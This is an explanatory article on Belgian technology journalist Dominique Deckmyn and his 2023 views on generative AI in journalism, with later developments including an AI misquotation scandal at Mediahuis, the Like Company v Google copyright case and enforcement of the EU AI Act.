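# Dominique Deckmyn on generative AI and technology policy

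## Who Dominique Deckmyn is and which of his texts can be read

Dominique Deckmyn is a Belgian technology journalist at De Standaard, a Flemish daily newspaper based in Brussels and published in Dutch. His subjects include generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of existing material to produce text, images or other content on request. De Standaard dates from 1918 and belongs to Mediahuis, an Antwerp company that also publishes newspapers in the Netherlands, Ireland, Luxembourg and Germany.

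Deckmyn was 56 when De Journalist (2023), the magazine of the Flemish journalists' union, interviewed him in June 2023. The fullest account of his career is me.sh's *Dominique Deckmyn*, an unsigned, undated and rather promotional profile on a networking site. According to the profile, he started as a journalist at Computerpress, became a news editor at the trade publishers Riverland Publications and VNU Business Publications, and covered the American market for VNU. He then became a senior writer at Computerworld, an American trade paper for people who run companies' computer systems.

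One article he wrote for that paper, *More Managers Monitor E-mail* (Deckmyn, 1999), survives. It reported on a Computerworld survey of employers who feared lawsuits and leaked secrets and were moving from spot checks of their workers' e-mail to systematic scanning. The article was trade journalism for software buyers, but it was also about what employers get to read.

According to me.sh, Deckmyn founded and edited two magazines on the business use of technology between 2000 and 2008, Smart Business Strategies and IT Professional. The profile also lists him as editor in chief at Minoc Business Press. This is consistent with *William Visterin*, Fonds Pascal Decroos' biographical page on another Flemish IT journalist, which describes Smart Business as a Minoc monthly meant to give a company's managers a shared language for computing. Deckmyn then managed De Standaard Online for two years, when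 Corelio still owned the newspaper, but found he preferred reporting and returned to it on the paper's media desk.

The profile reads like an expanded CV, and other sources confirm only his jobs at Computerworld and De Standaard. The other career steps have little bearing on his views on AI, but his early experience with the web is relevant. According to the profile, he was using the web as a professional tool in 1993 and reporting online from 1998. He told De Journalist that one has to go back to the rise of the internet to find a productivity gain on the scale of generative AI, a comparison with a technology he had worked with from near the start. He also told De Journalist that he had always been fairly optimistic about technology.

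Johan Deckmyn, of the EU copyright case Deckmyn v Vandersteen, is a different person from Dominique Deckmyn. He is a politician of the Flemish party Vlaams Belang and, as a senator, was one of the rapporteurs of *L'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, by Deckmyn, Segers and Keuten, a Belgian parliamentary report on AI from the 2025–2026 session.

### The column, the help rubric and the earlier work on ethics

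In the June 2023 interview, Deckmyn mentioned three kinds of article that he wrote regularly. De Technocraat ("The Technocrat") was his column. De Handleiding ("The Manual") was a regular feature of the newspaper in which he sometimes explained a technical problem to readers. He also liked to write pieces looking back on the history of the internet. He thought a chatbot was much closer to taking over De Handleiding than his column, and this hurt because he enjoyed writing the feature.

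It is uncertain whether De Technocraat still appears. In June 2023, Deckmyn spoke of it as still running. me.sh lists him as a current journalist and a "former columnist" at De Standaard, but gives no date and does not name the column. The simplest reading is that De Technocraat stopped sometime after that summer, but the entry could also refer to an earlier column, so it is weak evidence that De Technocraat has ended.

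Deckmyn worked on the ethics of AI well before chatbots made the subject popular. The University of Vienna's publication list has two De Standaard pieces under the names of Deckmyn and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the university. They are *Als je leven in handen van algoritmes ligt* ("When your life is in the hands of algorithms", 2019) and *We moeten durven kiezen voor ethische technologie* ("We must dare to choose ethical technology", 2020).

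The list gives no genre for either entry. Deckmyn and Coeckelbergh may have written together, or the university may have recorded an interview under both names. The 2020 title sounds like something an interviewee said, and if it was an interview, the call for ethical technology is Coeckelbergh's. Either way, the two entries show that Deckmyn was dealing with the subject, with a specialist, almost four years before ChatGPT.

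### How a language model works

ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, writes its answers with a language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of Belgium is", a good model gives nearly all the probability to "Brussels" and divides the small remainder among "Antwerp" and tens of thousands of other tokens. To write an answer, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

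Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, which run to many billions in a large model. The training program feeds the model a passage, has it predict the next token, and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability was one half, the penalty is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats the process with more text. The parameters come to encode the rules of grammar and the names of capital cities because these help with prediction, though nobody enters them directly.

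In *Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* ("I did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough"), Deckmyn (2023) told the history of training neural networks on text through Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of the field. Bengio had begun this work some twenty years earlier. Deckmyn explained neural networks to newspaper readers as computer programs inspired by the workings of brain cells. The first networks and text collections were very small, but the results were already interesting. An attention mechanism, which lets a model take better account of context, followed in 2014. In Bengio's university laboratory it worked only a little better than existing systems. Google then built a larger network with it and trained it on more data, with stunning results. Bengio said that the recipe hardly needed to change after that, and that larger models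 trained for longer on more text kept getting better.

Training a model to predict text isn't enough to make it a helpful assistant, since it may follow a question with another question. So developers add a second round of training, which Deckmyn referred to in De Journalist as reinforcement learning with human feedback. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A separate program learns to predict those judgements and scores new answers, and the developers adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

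A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up and presents as fact. It results from the procedure above, because the penalty in the first round depends on which token came next in the training text, not on whether the sentence was true. The computational linguist Walter Daelemans wrote in *ChatGPT* that for such models there is no distinction between fiction and non-fiction. A model may have learned almost nothing about an obscure painter but a lot about how sentences about birthplaces are written, so when asked where the painter was born, it will often name a town anyway. The second round of training can discourage this, but only as far as the people comparing the answers notice the error, which is hard when the false answer is fluent.

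Some chatbots also look things up. Microsoft's search engine Bing, which Deckmyn mentions often, finds web pages relevant to a question and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. A newspaper article can therefore reach a chatbot's user either because the model was trained on it months earlier or because the search engine retrieved it when the user asked the question. Looking things up reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, because the model can still garble the retrieved text.

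In 2023, Deckmyn said that a language model "remains a statistical machine" that has no opinion of its own and can at most simulate one. This is accurate about how the models are trained, but it is less informative than it seems about what they can do. Bengio told him that summer that he, too, had expected these systems to fail on questions unlike anything in their training data, but that they mostly did not.

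### From November 2022 to the summer of 2023

Deckmyn's statements date from a few crowded months.

- 30 November 2022: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announces ChatGPT, according to Lauwaert (2025), in *Wat niemand ons vertelt (ook ChatGPT niet)*. Its model is GPT-3.5. A million people reportedly sign up within five days; Netflix had needed three and a half months for its first million, as Onze Taal's *Overstelpen computers ons straks met onzin?* noted.
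- February 2023: Microsoft puts a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology into Bing. Google follows in March with its own, Bard.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a clearly stronger model.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the pause letter, which asks for a halt of at least six months in developing the most advanced AI systems. Bengio is among the signatories.
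- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, publishes the extinction statement. In one sentence, AI researchers and company heads rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- June 2023: De Journalist prints its interview with Deckmyn. On 14 June the European Parliament votes on its version of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, which remains a draft until 2024.
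- 1 July 2023: De Standaard prints Deckmyn's interview with Bengio.

When Deckmyn says AI cannot yet do something, he is talking about GPT-4 and the chatbots of that spring. His remarks about the EU AI Act concern a draft that was still being negotiated.

### One interview given, one interview conducted

De Standaard sells its journalism by subscription, but anyone can read the Bengio interview because a Dutch-language website reproduces it with the publisher's permission. The journalists' union has also put the June issue of its magazine online. Deckmyn conducts the Bengio interview and is himself interviewed in the magazine, so the two texts are evidence of different things.

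Deckmyn's interview with Bengio, held by video link, opened a series called Zieners ("Seers") about forward-looking thinkers. Most of the article is Bengio's opinion, and the headline about not taking the dangers seriously enough refers to Bengio, not Deckmyn. The answers are in Dutch, but Bengio is a researcher from Montreal and the two probably spoke English or French, in which case the wording is partly Deckmyn's.

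Deckmyn's own contribution is the choice of about two dozen questions. They show what he thought newspaper readers should hear about in July 2023 and where he saw a weak spot to press on, but not how he would have answered. For instance, he asked whether OpenAI had been irresponsible to be the first to bring this technology to market. An interviewer can ask that because he believes it was, because others do, or because the question is likely to get a good answer.

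Deckmyn speaks a little in his own voice in the passages between the questions, where he introduces Bengio and explains the technology. He calls the developments of the preceding months bewildering and writes of breakthroughs never seen before, which indicates that he was impressed. On whether machines will get out of hand, he only reports Bengio's views, using verbs such as "believes" and "regrets".

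The interview in De Journalist is a much better source for what Deckmyn himself thinks. Over four pages, Monica Moritz and Pol Deltour asked him about newsrooms, publishers and technology companies, and he answered in the first person, often referring to his own work. He criticised a new guideline from the Flemish press council and admitted to feeling threatened. But the interviewers chose the topics, and they were writing for a journalists' magazine, so his silence on other dangers of AI does not mean he dismissed them.

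It is also an edited text. The printed answers contain "ChatGTP", "GTP4" and a "chatbox", errors more likely to come from the transcription than from a technology reporter with thirty years' experience. His arguments are clear enough, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single word.

The magazine's cover needs the same care, because it cuts short a sentence from the interview. The full sentence is about an existential problem "for the news media", but the cover prints only "We are talking about an existential problem", alongside his name and the subject of AI. In June 2023, days after the extinction statement, a passer-by could easily have taken that for a warning about the end of humanity.

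## What generative AI changes in the work of journalists

In June 2023, Deckmyn agreed with his interviewers from De Journalist that newsrooms had published automatic text long before ChatGPT. Software already turned football data, such as scores and scorers' names, into text, and weather reports came from fixed templates. Readers found these items useful and did not confuse them with news articles. He still called ChatGPT a landslide. Unlike a template, which only fills in prepared blanks, a language model can generate text on almost any subject.

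Deckmyn's argument starts with productivity. He thought generative AI was the first new technology in a long while to let people do much more in less time. The smartphone had changed how people live and deal with one another, but mostly in their private lives. He expected generative AI to affect all office work, so he compared it to the internet instead.

Deckmyn was glad never to have to type out an interview again, and he thought AI offered fantastic possibilities for research, such as finding studies and statistics that a reporter did not know existed. Elisa Hulstaert, who covers AI for the Flemish weekly Knack, told VUB, a Brussels university, that software had turned her recording of more than two hours into 41 pages of text in ten minutes. But she still had to check the figures, pick out the essentials and structure the article, and she warned publishers not to expect articles twice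 as fast.

Deckmyn's own reservation was that the dull tasks, in hindsight, were often not so dull. They gave him a breather between bouts of harder thinking, and some gave him pleasure or professional pride.

### Which writing loses value

Deckmyn reasoned that if a piece by generative AI is as good as his, his own writing is worth less. He would have to convince his employer that he was better, even though a hurried reader might not notice the difference.

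Deckmyn gave the example that if Keith Richards of The Rolling Stones died, anyone from an amateur to a large news company could have an AI-written obituary online within two minutes. The same went for an article with ten tips for impressing a new employer, which a chatbot wrote at about the level of a young journalist. Deckmyn's nightmare was a crowd of cheap websites carrying much the same news as De Standaard at almost the same moment, without a comparable newsroom or even any journalists. He wondered whether paid media should stop publishing service articles, although journalists enjoy writing them and readers enjoy them too.

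Deckmyn considered reporters vulnerable if they only google some information and turn it into a story no better written than GPT-4 would manage. He thought they added little for an employer and could lose their jobs when the economy turns bad. He believed a very good writer would still make a difference, and he did not expect whole categories of journalists to have to leave at once.

When interviewers asked whether productivity gains for publishers would be bad for journalism, Deckmyn predicted more winners than losers in office work generally. He based this on little more than his long-standing optimism about technology. Even if he is right, journalism could be among the losers. Hulstaert was more pessimistic about her own profession. She told VUB that people would always be needed, but she feared that fewer of them would be.

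The journalists' union VVJ later studied the question more systematically. *De impact van generatieve AI op het journalistieke beroep* (2025) identifies copy editors, layout and graphic staff, freelancers and beginners as the four groups at risk. Only the beginners clearly match Deckmyn's account. He valued excellent writers and experienced checkers but did not explain how beginners would become either once the simple assignments were gone.

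A colleague of Deckmyn's got an AI tool to write a column in his style, but whole paragraphs turned out to come from an opinion piece on CNN's website. Deckmyn called this plain plagiarism. The column is also poor evidence that a model could replace him, since a human columnist had written part of it. If the tool was Bing, which gives its model the text of web pages, the copying is easy to explain.

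### Experience, error and partisanship

In Deckmyn's view, a reporter's first-hand experience gains value. After a train accident, ChatGPT can quickly write a good sidebar on earlier accidents, but it cannot report what it was like to be there. A human journalist is present in the real world and senses the atmosphere in a room, so Deckmyn's intuition was that journalists would have to put more of their experience into their writing.

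The interviewers asked whether AI might not learn this too. Deckmyn replied that a bot could write as a man in his sixties about what The Rolling Stones had meant to him, but it would make up some anecdotes, while his own would be real. That difference would remain however well the models wrote. But it only helps a newspaper if readers have grounds to believe that the real anecdote happened, because the invented one may read just as well.

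Editors can't always tell when a writer has used AI either. In April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press published an opinion column on the gig economy and then discovered that its writer had used AI and was not the person they claimed to be, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication that keeps a list of such cases. The opinion editor took the blame. Personal writing therefore needs checking as much as any other kind, perhaps more.

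The interviewers also objected that the public wanted more objective journalism, while Deckmyn was asking for more personal journalism. His answer depends on distinguishing between error, which is a false statement of fact, personal experience, which is what the reporter saw or felt, and partisanship, which means favouring one side. A reporter at the train accident can give the correct number of injured, admit to being shaken and still be fair to both the railway company and its critics. A language model can produce an impersonal paragraph with the wrong number in it. Deckmyn rejected the idea that the journalist is subjective and the model objective, because the model experiences nothing and reproduces patterns from texts.

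The distinction is sound, but readers may not apply it. The same issue of De Journalist reported on University of Antwerp research that found Flemish political coverage largely impartial. Yet about two thirds of the Flemish people surveyed thought their own news medium was partisan to some degree. The average partisanship score they gave rose from 1.3 in 2018 to 1.7 in 2022, on a scale from 0 to 5. People who already see bias where researchers measure little could easily mistake a reporter's feelings for political bias.

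Deckmyn wanted journalists to be open about what is news and what is opinion, so the news site Semafor interested him. Its journalists first report the news as soberly as possible, then give their opinion under a separate heading, and finally add someone else's opposing view without comment. Deckmyn called this refreshing and more future-proof than many other ideas about the press. The format breaks with the tradition of keeping news and opinion apart, but it probably doesn't breach Flemish press ethics. The code of the Raad voor de Journalistiek (2023), the Flemish Council for Journalism, requires journalists to make the difference between reporting and commentary clear to the public, but it doesn't require different people to write them.

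### Errors, and the promise to use no AI

Deckmyn saw a great danger of errors in the short term, because language models hallucinate. He also expected hackers and troll farms to work faster and on a larger scale with GPT-4, and fake pictures to become easier to make than with Photoshop. Still, he found some comfort in the thought that the more rubbish circulates, the more a news brand is worth if its journalists check every incoming report and photograph.

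By the same reasoning, a newspaper's own mistakes damage its brand, including any machine errors its journalists miss. Deckmyn said that only journalists with good background knowledge could proofread AI-written text, because the errors are often hard to spot. Even then, nobody could guarantee that the text was as reliable as one the journalists had written themselves.

Experience at McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, supports Deckmyn. The Columbia Journalism Review described how reporters there had to compare machine-written copy with their own material and catch inaccuracies they would never have introduced. They still missed one. McClatchy said its journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it as factual, and that an editor later changed a line because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. It was a small matter, but the checking also reduces the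 productivity gain.

The danger also lasted longer than "short term" suggests. In August 2025, De Standaard printed *AI mag niet liegen in naam van Claus”, maar doet het wel* (Schaevers, 2025), about asking ChatGPT for a poem from a famous collection by the Flemish writer Hugo Claus. ChatGPT made up the verses, including the line "My mother is a cow". Schaevers, who is Claus's biographer, saw the problem immediately, but a reader who had never read the collection might not have.

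A newspaper can also promise to stay away from AI. The interviewers told Deckmyn that the Dutch daily De Volkskrant, followed by the Flemish De Morgen, had solemnly banned AI content. He thought this was a very strong statement to readers and raised the value of the brand, like a kitchen company advertising that it builds its kitchens in Belgium. But he doubted the ban would last, because the rock group Queen had boasted for years of using no synthesizers and ended up using them. He also thought it would be hard to enforce once every word processor had a built-in text generator.

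Deckmyn's guess about readers looks good three years later. According to the headline of *Ons publiek gebruikt steeds meer AI* (Goutier, 2026), a column in the Dutch trade magazine Villamedia, the audience uses more and more AI but thinks journalists shouldn't. As long as that is so, a ban has commercial value. The difficulty Deckmyn raised remains, though: a newspaper that advertises a ban it can't enforce has more to lose from a single breach.

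### The Council's guideline

In the spring of 2023, the Council for Journalism added a guideline on AI to its code. Deckmyn was disappointed that the council simply assumed journalists would find AI-written articles acceptable, which he thought deserved a thorough debate first. The guideline reminded him of the rules on native advertising, which allow advertising made to look like journalism as long as it is labelled as advertising. He predicted that publishers would not hesitate, and that the guideline could only speed up the arrival of AI-written articles.

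The text supports his point about the assumption. It opens by stating that AI can play a role in gathering, editing, producing and distributing news, and does not address whether AI should write articles at all. It has two main conditions. The editor in chief remains responsible for everything the newsroom publishes, however it was produced. The newsroom must also tell readers when an automated process has produced an item wholly or partly, and must refer to the underlying sources as far as possible. A further rule covers news selected based on a reader's profile or habits.

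The Council explained its reasons in the April issue of De Journalist (2023). It was the first press council in Europe to put such a guideline in its code, and it had finished just in time, as ChatGPT was already being widely debated. Its *Jaarverslag 2022* (2023) describes the code as never quite finished, because it has to keep up with developments in the media. Pol Deltour, the union's general secretary, welcomed the guideline in an editorial but warned that it did not settle questions such as training, copyright and the protection of sources. Two months later, he was one of Deckmyn's two interviewers.

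The Council had debated the issue for two years, but it started well before ChatGPT, when automatic news meant football results and personalised home pages. The technology had changed by the time it finished, which makes Deckmyn's complaint easier to understand.

His comparison with advertising is less fair. The code doesn't count advertisements as journalism and requires only that readers can clearly tell the two apart, for example by a label or a different layout. But AI-written articles have to meet all the rules for journalism, including those on checking information and avoiding plagiarism. A label would not have excused the column with CNN's paragraphs in it. The guideline is also stricter than the EU AI Act, which, as Erasmushogeschool noted, doesn't require disclosure when a human has reviewed the content under editorial responsibility.

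The prediction about publishers is harder to judge. Drimble's *AI-enthousiasme bij Vlaamse mediaprofessionals vlakt af* (October 2026) reported that AI's advance in the Flemish media seemed to be levelling off, according to the third AI Media Barometer of the Arteveldehogeschool, a university college in Ghent. That doesn't look like a rush to adopt AI, but the finding concerns AI in general, and nobody knows what publishers would have done without the guideline.

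Deckmyn also put some of the blame on the media themselves. He said media companies had too often made big technological decisions without much input from journalists, and journalists had often not been interested. This had changed in the preceding months, including at Mediahuis, and he urged colleagues to study the subject, form an opinion and make it heard.

### The Vandermeersch case

In March 2026, an AI scandal hit Deckmyn's publisher, Mediahuis. Peter Vandermeersch had been editor in chief of De Standaard and then of the Dutch newspaper NRC, and later ran the company's Irish business. Since October 2025 he had written a newsletter as its fellow for "Journalism and Society", a job that included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms.

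Menno van den Bos, a freelancer working for NRC, could not find some of the newsletter's quotations in the publications they supposedly came from. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that NRC found dozens of false quotes in 15 of 53 pieces. Seven of the people quoted confirmed to NRC that they had not made the statements in those publications or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else.

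In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch explained that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise reports and had relied on the summaries. As a result, he said, he had presented as quotes what should have been paraphrase. He also admitted that he had known some quotes were wrong and had not corrected them. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a woman he had misquoted objected that there was nothing to paraphrase, because the words had never existed.

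The case confirms Deckmyn's warning that these errors are hard to spot, even for a senior journalist like Vandermeersch, who had repeatedly warned colleagues about this very mistake. Deckmyn worried about articles written by AI and proofread by people. But Vandermeersch's errors came from using AI to summarise documents, which Deckmyn had not considered dangerous and had included among the practical tasks for which AI was very welcome. A ban that covers only AI-generated articles would not prevent such errors.

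Mediahuis clearly thought Vandermeersch's use of AI quotes had damaged its brand. According to the Irish Examiner, its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said in a statement that the company had strict rules on diligence, human oversight and transparency, that this should never have happened, and that it had decided to suspend Vandermeersch temporarily. The Brussels Times also named De Standaard in its headline, *Former De Standaard editor-in-chief suspended for using AI quotes*, although the newsletter was not De Standaard's own. The reports give no figures on whether readers trusted Mediahuis less or cancelled subscriptions. NRC, itself a Mediahuis title, may even have gained from exposing its former editor, which would fit Deckmyn's idea that errors elsewhere raise the value of a newspaper that checks.

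Fintan O'Toole drew a harsher conclusion in The Irish Times (2026), that the responsible use of AI in newsrooms is not to use it. Beyond the risk of getting caught, he argues that the journalist doesn't really know whether an AI-written article is true, even when it happens to be accurate. That is a strong argument against publishing such articles and against quoting from a summary without opening the original. It is much weaker against transcription, because the reporter was at the interview and can play back the recording.

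## AI companies, news archives and European law

Deckmyn feared AI's effect on readers more than its effect on newsroom tasks. He told De Journalist that chatbots were a powerful new competitor and encouraged newspaper readers to deal with the news in a very different way, which he saw as an "existential problem" for the news media.

The interviewers remarked that big technology companies kept building AI at top speed despite calls to slow down, most recently from the Watergate reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein. Deckmyn did not address those calls, but replied that chatbots work only because they have access to reliable news media. His nightmare was that Bing would automatically copy all of his newspaper's texts and almost instantly combine the best ideas and analyses from De Standaard and De Morgen. Worse, the result might turn up all over the internet. He asked how a newspaper would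 then draw people to its site, and who would still buy a subscription.

The argument has three premises. A chatbot can report the news only because journalists reported it first. If it immediately recombines their reports, people have less reason to visit the newspaper or subscribe. Newspapers need subscription money to pay for the reporting.

The claim about chatbots is exaggerated if it covers everything they do, since they can write a recipe or correct a computer program without any newspaper. It holds up well for current events, because a chatbot has to look up yesterday's strike, which happened after its model was trained, and most of what it finds will be journalism.

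Newspapers do also depend on subscribers, though not entirely. In the same issue of the magazine, Karl van den Broeck, editor in chief of the Flemish news site Apache, contrasted newspapers that live mainly on subscriptions with free sites such as BuzzFeed, which relied on Facebook for their audience and faltered when Facebook showed its users less news. This is a useful precedent for Deckmyn because a technology company damaged a publisher by changing what it displayed. But the large Flemish media groups have more financial support than BuzzFeed had. Van den Broeck also pointed out that they had received 35 million euros of public recovery money the year before, and that the state paid for cheap postal delivery.

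In June 2023, the drop in clicks was only a prediction. The Pew Research Center tested it by tracking the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in about 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The study was observational. Google shows summaries more often for some searches than for others, and people might have clicked less after those searches anyway. The figures also cover all kinds of searches, not only those for news.

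Still, they point in the direction Deckmyn expected, and so does Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), which reports that online media have seen traffic dwindle as AI summaries replace lists of links. It is much less certain that lost clicks lead to lost subscriptions, because a subscriber who opens the newspaper's app every morning doesn't come through Google. Occasional visitors disappear first, and a newspaper that finds its new subscribers among them may not notice the damage for years.

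### Blocking, and a publisher's own chatbot

The interviewers suggested that publishers should shield their journalism better. Deckmyn conceded that it would be very hard to keep American news from the models, but he thought a publisher in Flanders could block, for instance, an analysis of a domestic issue.

He did not explain the difference, but it probably comes from the number of sources. Hundreds of outlets cover an American election, and a chatbot needs only one that doesn't block it, while perhaps three newspapers will analyse a Flemish school reform in depth. Even then, blocking protects the analysis better than the news, because the public broadcaster VRT publishes the basic facts free online.

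News publishers can try to block AI crawlers with a robots.txt file or a paywall. The file lists the crawlers a publisher wants to keep out, but they can ignore it. A paywall is a real barrier if the server withholds the text instead of just hiding it on the screen. Neither method removes articles from a model that has already been trained on them. If one crawler serves both a search engine and an AI system, a newspaper that blocks it also disappears from the search results. Deckmyn anticipated this link between search and AI. He said that Google and the publishers were already discussing the price of indexing, and that the technology companies believed indexing also entitled them to scrape the texts and train their AI systems on them.

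His other proposal was for publishers to put their own chatbots online, each trained only on the publisher's archive. Taken literally, this would not work well, because an archive contains too little text. A newspaper that published 100 articles of 500 words every day for 25 years would have an archive of about 456 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, several hundred times as much. A publisher can instead have an existing model answer from articles retrieved from the archive. This is practical, but the publisher then depends on a technology company's model, unless it runs one that anyone can download. Its chatbot would also draw on only one publisher's journalism, whereas the attraction of Bing in Deckmyn's nightmare scenario was that it combined the journalism of several.

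He wanted publishers to settle these matters urgently because he found the acceleration of AI breathtaking and frightening. He was somewhat reassured that the press had recognised the danger quickly this time, unlike when the internet arrived.

### Like Company v Google

Deckmyn expected a serious conflict between publishers and technology companies. One such conflict has reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Budapest over the chatbot Gemini. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Like Company alleges that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and that the chatbot repeatedly reproduced them between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret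 EU law on both points.

Two provisions of the 2019 copyright directive matter most. Article 15 gives press publishers a right over how online services use their publications. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, or automated analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use.

The Court heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. On 3 November Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court's judges, delivered a non-binding opinion. The judges have not yet given judgment.

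*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) summarises the publishers' complaint, which is very close to Deckmyn's. The publishers object that chatbots draw on scraped articles without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles, threatening their revenue and eventually their viability.

Szpunar's advice on training is unfavourable to publishers. He considers the questions hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google used Like Company's articles for training and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He adds that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training without payment. If the judges agree, a newspaper's main protection will be to reserve its rights, so Deckmyn's idea of blocking would serve a legal purpose as well as a technical one.

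Szpunar is more favourable to AI companies when it comes to the chatbot's answers. The publisher's right covers the way an article expresses the news, not the facts, which nobody owns. On the right to reproduce an article, he considers whether the chatbot obtained it unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. He also considers whether the answer only relates facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Google would be liable if such copying were inherent in its business model, or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures to prevent the copying.

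The point about paywalls is welcome for De Standaard, but the test doesn't address much of what Deckmyn feared. Suppose the newspaper works out that a pension reform will cost twice what the minister says, and a chatbot explains that finding in three sentences of its own. The reader may well skip the article. Because the chatbot has taken facts and ideas but not the wording, the newspaper can lose that reader without any infringement of its rights. Deckmyn was worried about exactly this loss of a newspaper's "best ideas and analyses". Szpunar himself cautions that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

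In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, copyright scholars Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) call the publisher's complaint plausible but the Hungarian court's request problematic. They urge caution and would prefer the Court to say less.

### Who will pay

Deckmyn found it unacceptable for technology companies to "milk" journalists' work for free. He wondered what they would pay for archives containing copyrighted work, but didn't name a price or a way to set one.

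A Belgian law of 19 June 2022, passed a year before the interview, had already set up a procedure for publishers and online services to negotiate over the use of press publications. Subsidiaries of Google and Meta are among the companies contesting the law. *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) summarises a second opinion, in which Szpunar accepts that a public authority may supervise the talks and that the services may have to provide the information needed to work out a price. But both sides must remain free to end the talks without a contract. This opinion does not bind the judges either.

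The main difficulty is whether a publisher can realistically refuse a deal. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the Like Company opinion, 18 of them without a source. He objects mainly to the assumption that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found to be true.

That objection is especially strong in a small language area. If De Standaard alone refused to deal with Google, Gemini would lose little, but the newspaper could lose a good deal if refusing also made it harder to find. The few large Flemish publishers would be in a stronger position if they acted together, at least for domestic news, which Google would have trouble getting elsewhere. They would have almost nothing to withhold on American news, and Deckmyn conceded the same limit for blocking.

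### What the EU AI Act makes companies disclose

Deckmyn also said that, under the new EU AI Act, makers of language models must "at least" disclose which copyrighted texts they use without permission. The draft the European Parliament voted on in June 2023 required a sufficiently detailed public summary of the use of copyrighted training data. A summary need not identify individual texts, so the draft required less detail than Deckmyn suggested, but it also covered material used with the owner's permission.

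Article 53 of the adopted law requires a sufficiently detailed public summary of the content used for training, no longer just the copyrighted works. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. The template, published in July 2025, calls for large companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. De Standaard might therefore learn that its website was a major source, but not which articles a company had copied. A Flemish newspaper's website could also easily fall outside the top 10%. Article 53 also requires companies to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including any rights that publishers have reserved.

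None of this obliges a company to pay or to ask first, so "at least" was the right expression. Even a modest disclosure can be useful. Like Company's complaint about training, for example, ran into trouble partly because the company could not show that Google had used its articles.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The law as adopted also gave makers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests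 for information*. The office has also opened a complaint tool that any person or company, including a publisher, can use.

Critics doubt that the Office will use these powers enough. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that there have been complaints about the pace of enforcement and the resources for it. 高 (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that the Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, Brando Benifei, was angry that the EU had learned of a serious incident with OpenAI models from a company blog post. Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

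### What he asked Bengio

A few weeks later, Deckmyn interviewed Yoshua Bengio and asked him whether Europe was on the right track with the EU AI Act. Bengio feared that the Act was very cumbersome for such a fast-moving technology, and wanted a regulator that could update its rules quickly when new dangers appeared. He preferred the way a Canadian bill divided the work between the law and the regulator, though he noted that work on both texts had begun before ChatGPT. The interview did not cover copyright. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025. The EU system has some of the flexibility Bengio wanted, since the AI Office can revise its template without new legislation, and a code of practice fills in the duties of model makers. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

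Deckmyn then said that several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, were warning of great dangers and calling for regulation, and asked how sincere Altman was. Bengio said he did not know him well enough to judge. He thought Altman looked sincere, but found it not very coherent to ask for regulation and then declare the European law impossible to comply with. This criticism was somewhat harsh, because Altman had said in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply and would leave the EU if it could not, and within days he said it had no plans to leave.

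Deckmyn also asked Bengio whether OpenAI had been irresponsible in being the first to market the technology behind ChatGPT, which it had not invented. Without answering yes or no, Bengio said he believed OpenAI had combined existing elements remarkably well and had started out with a strong intention to deal with the risks. He had read that commercial pressure and competition might have weakened that intention, but he could not say for certain.

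## Warnings about loss of control and human extinction

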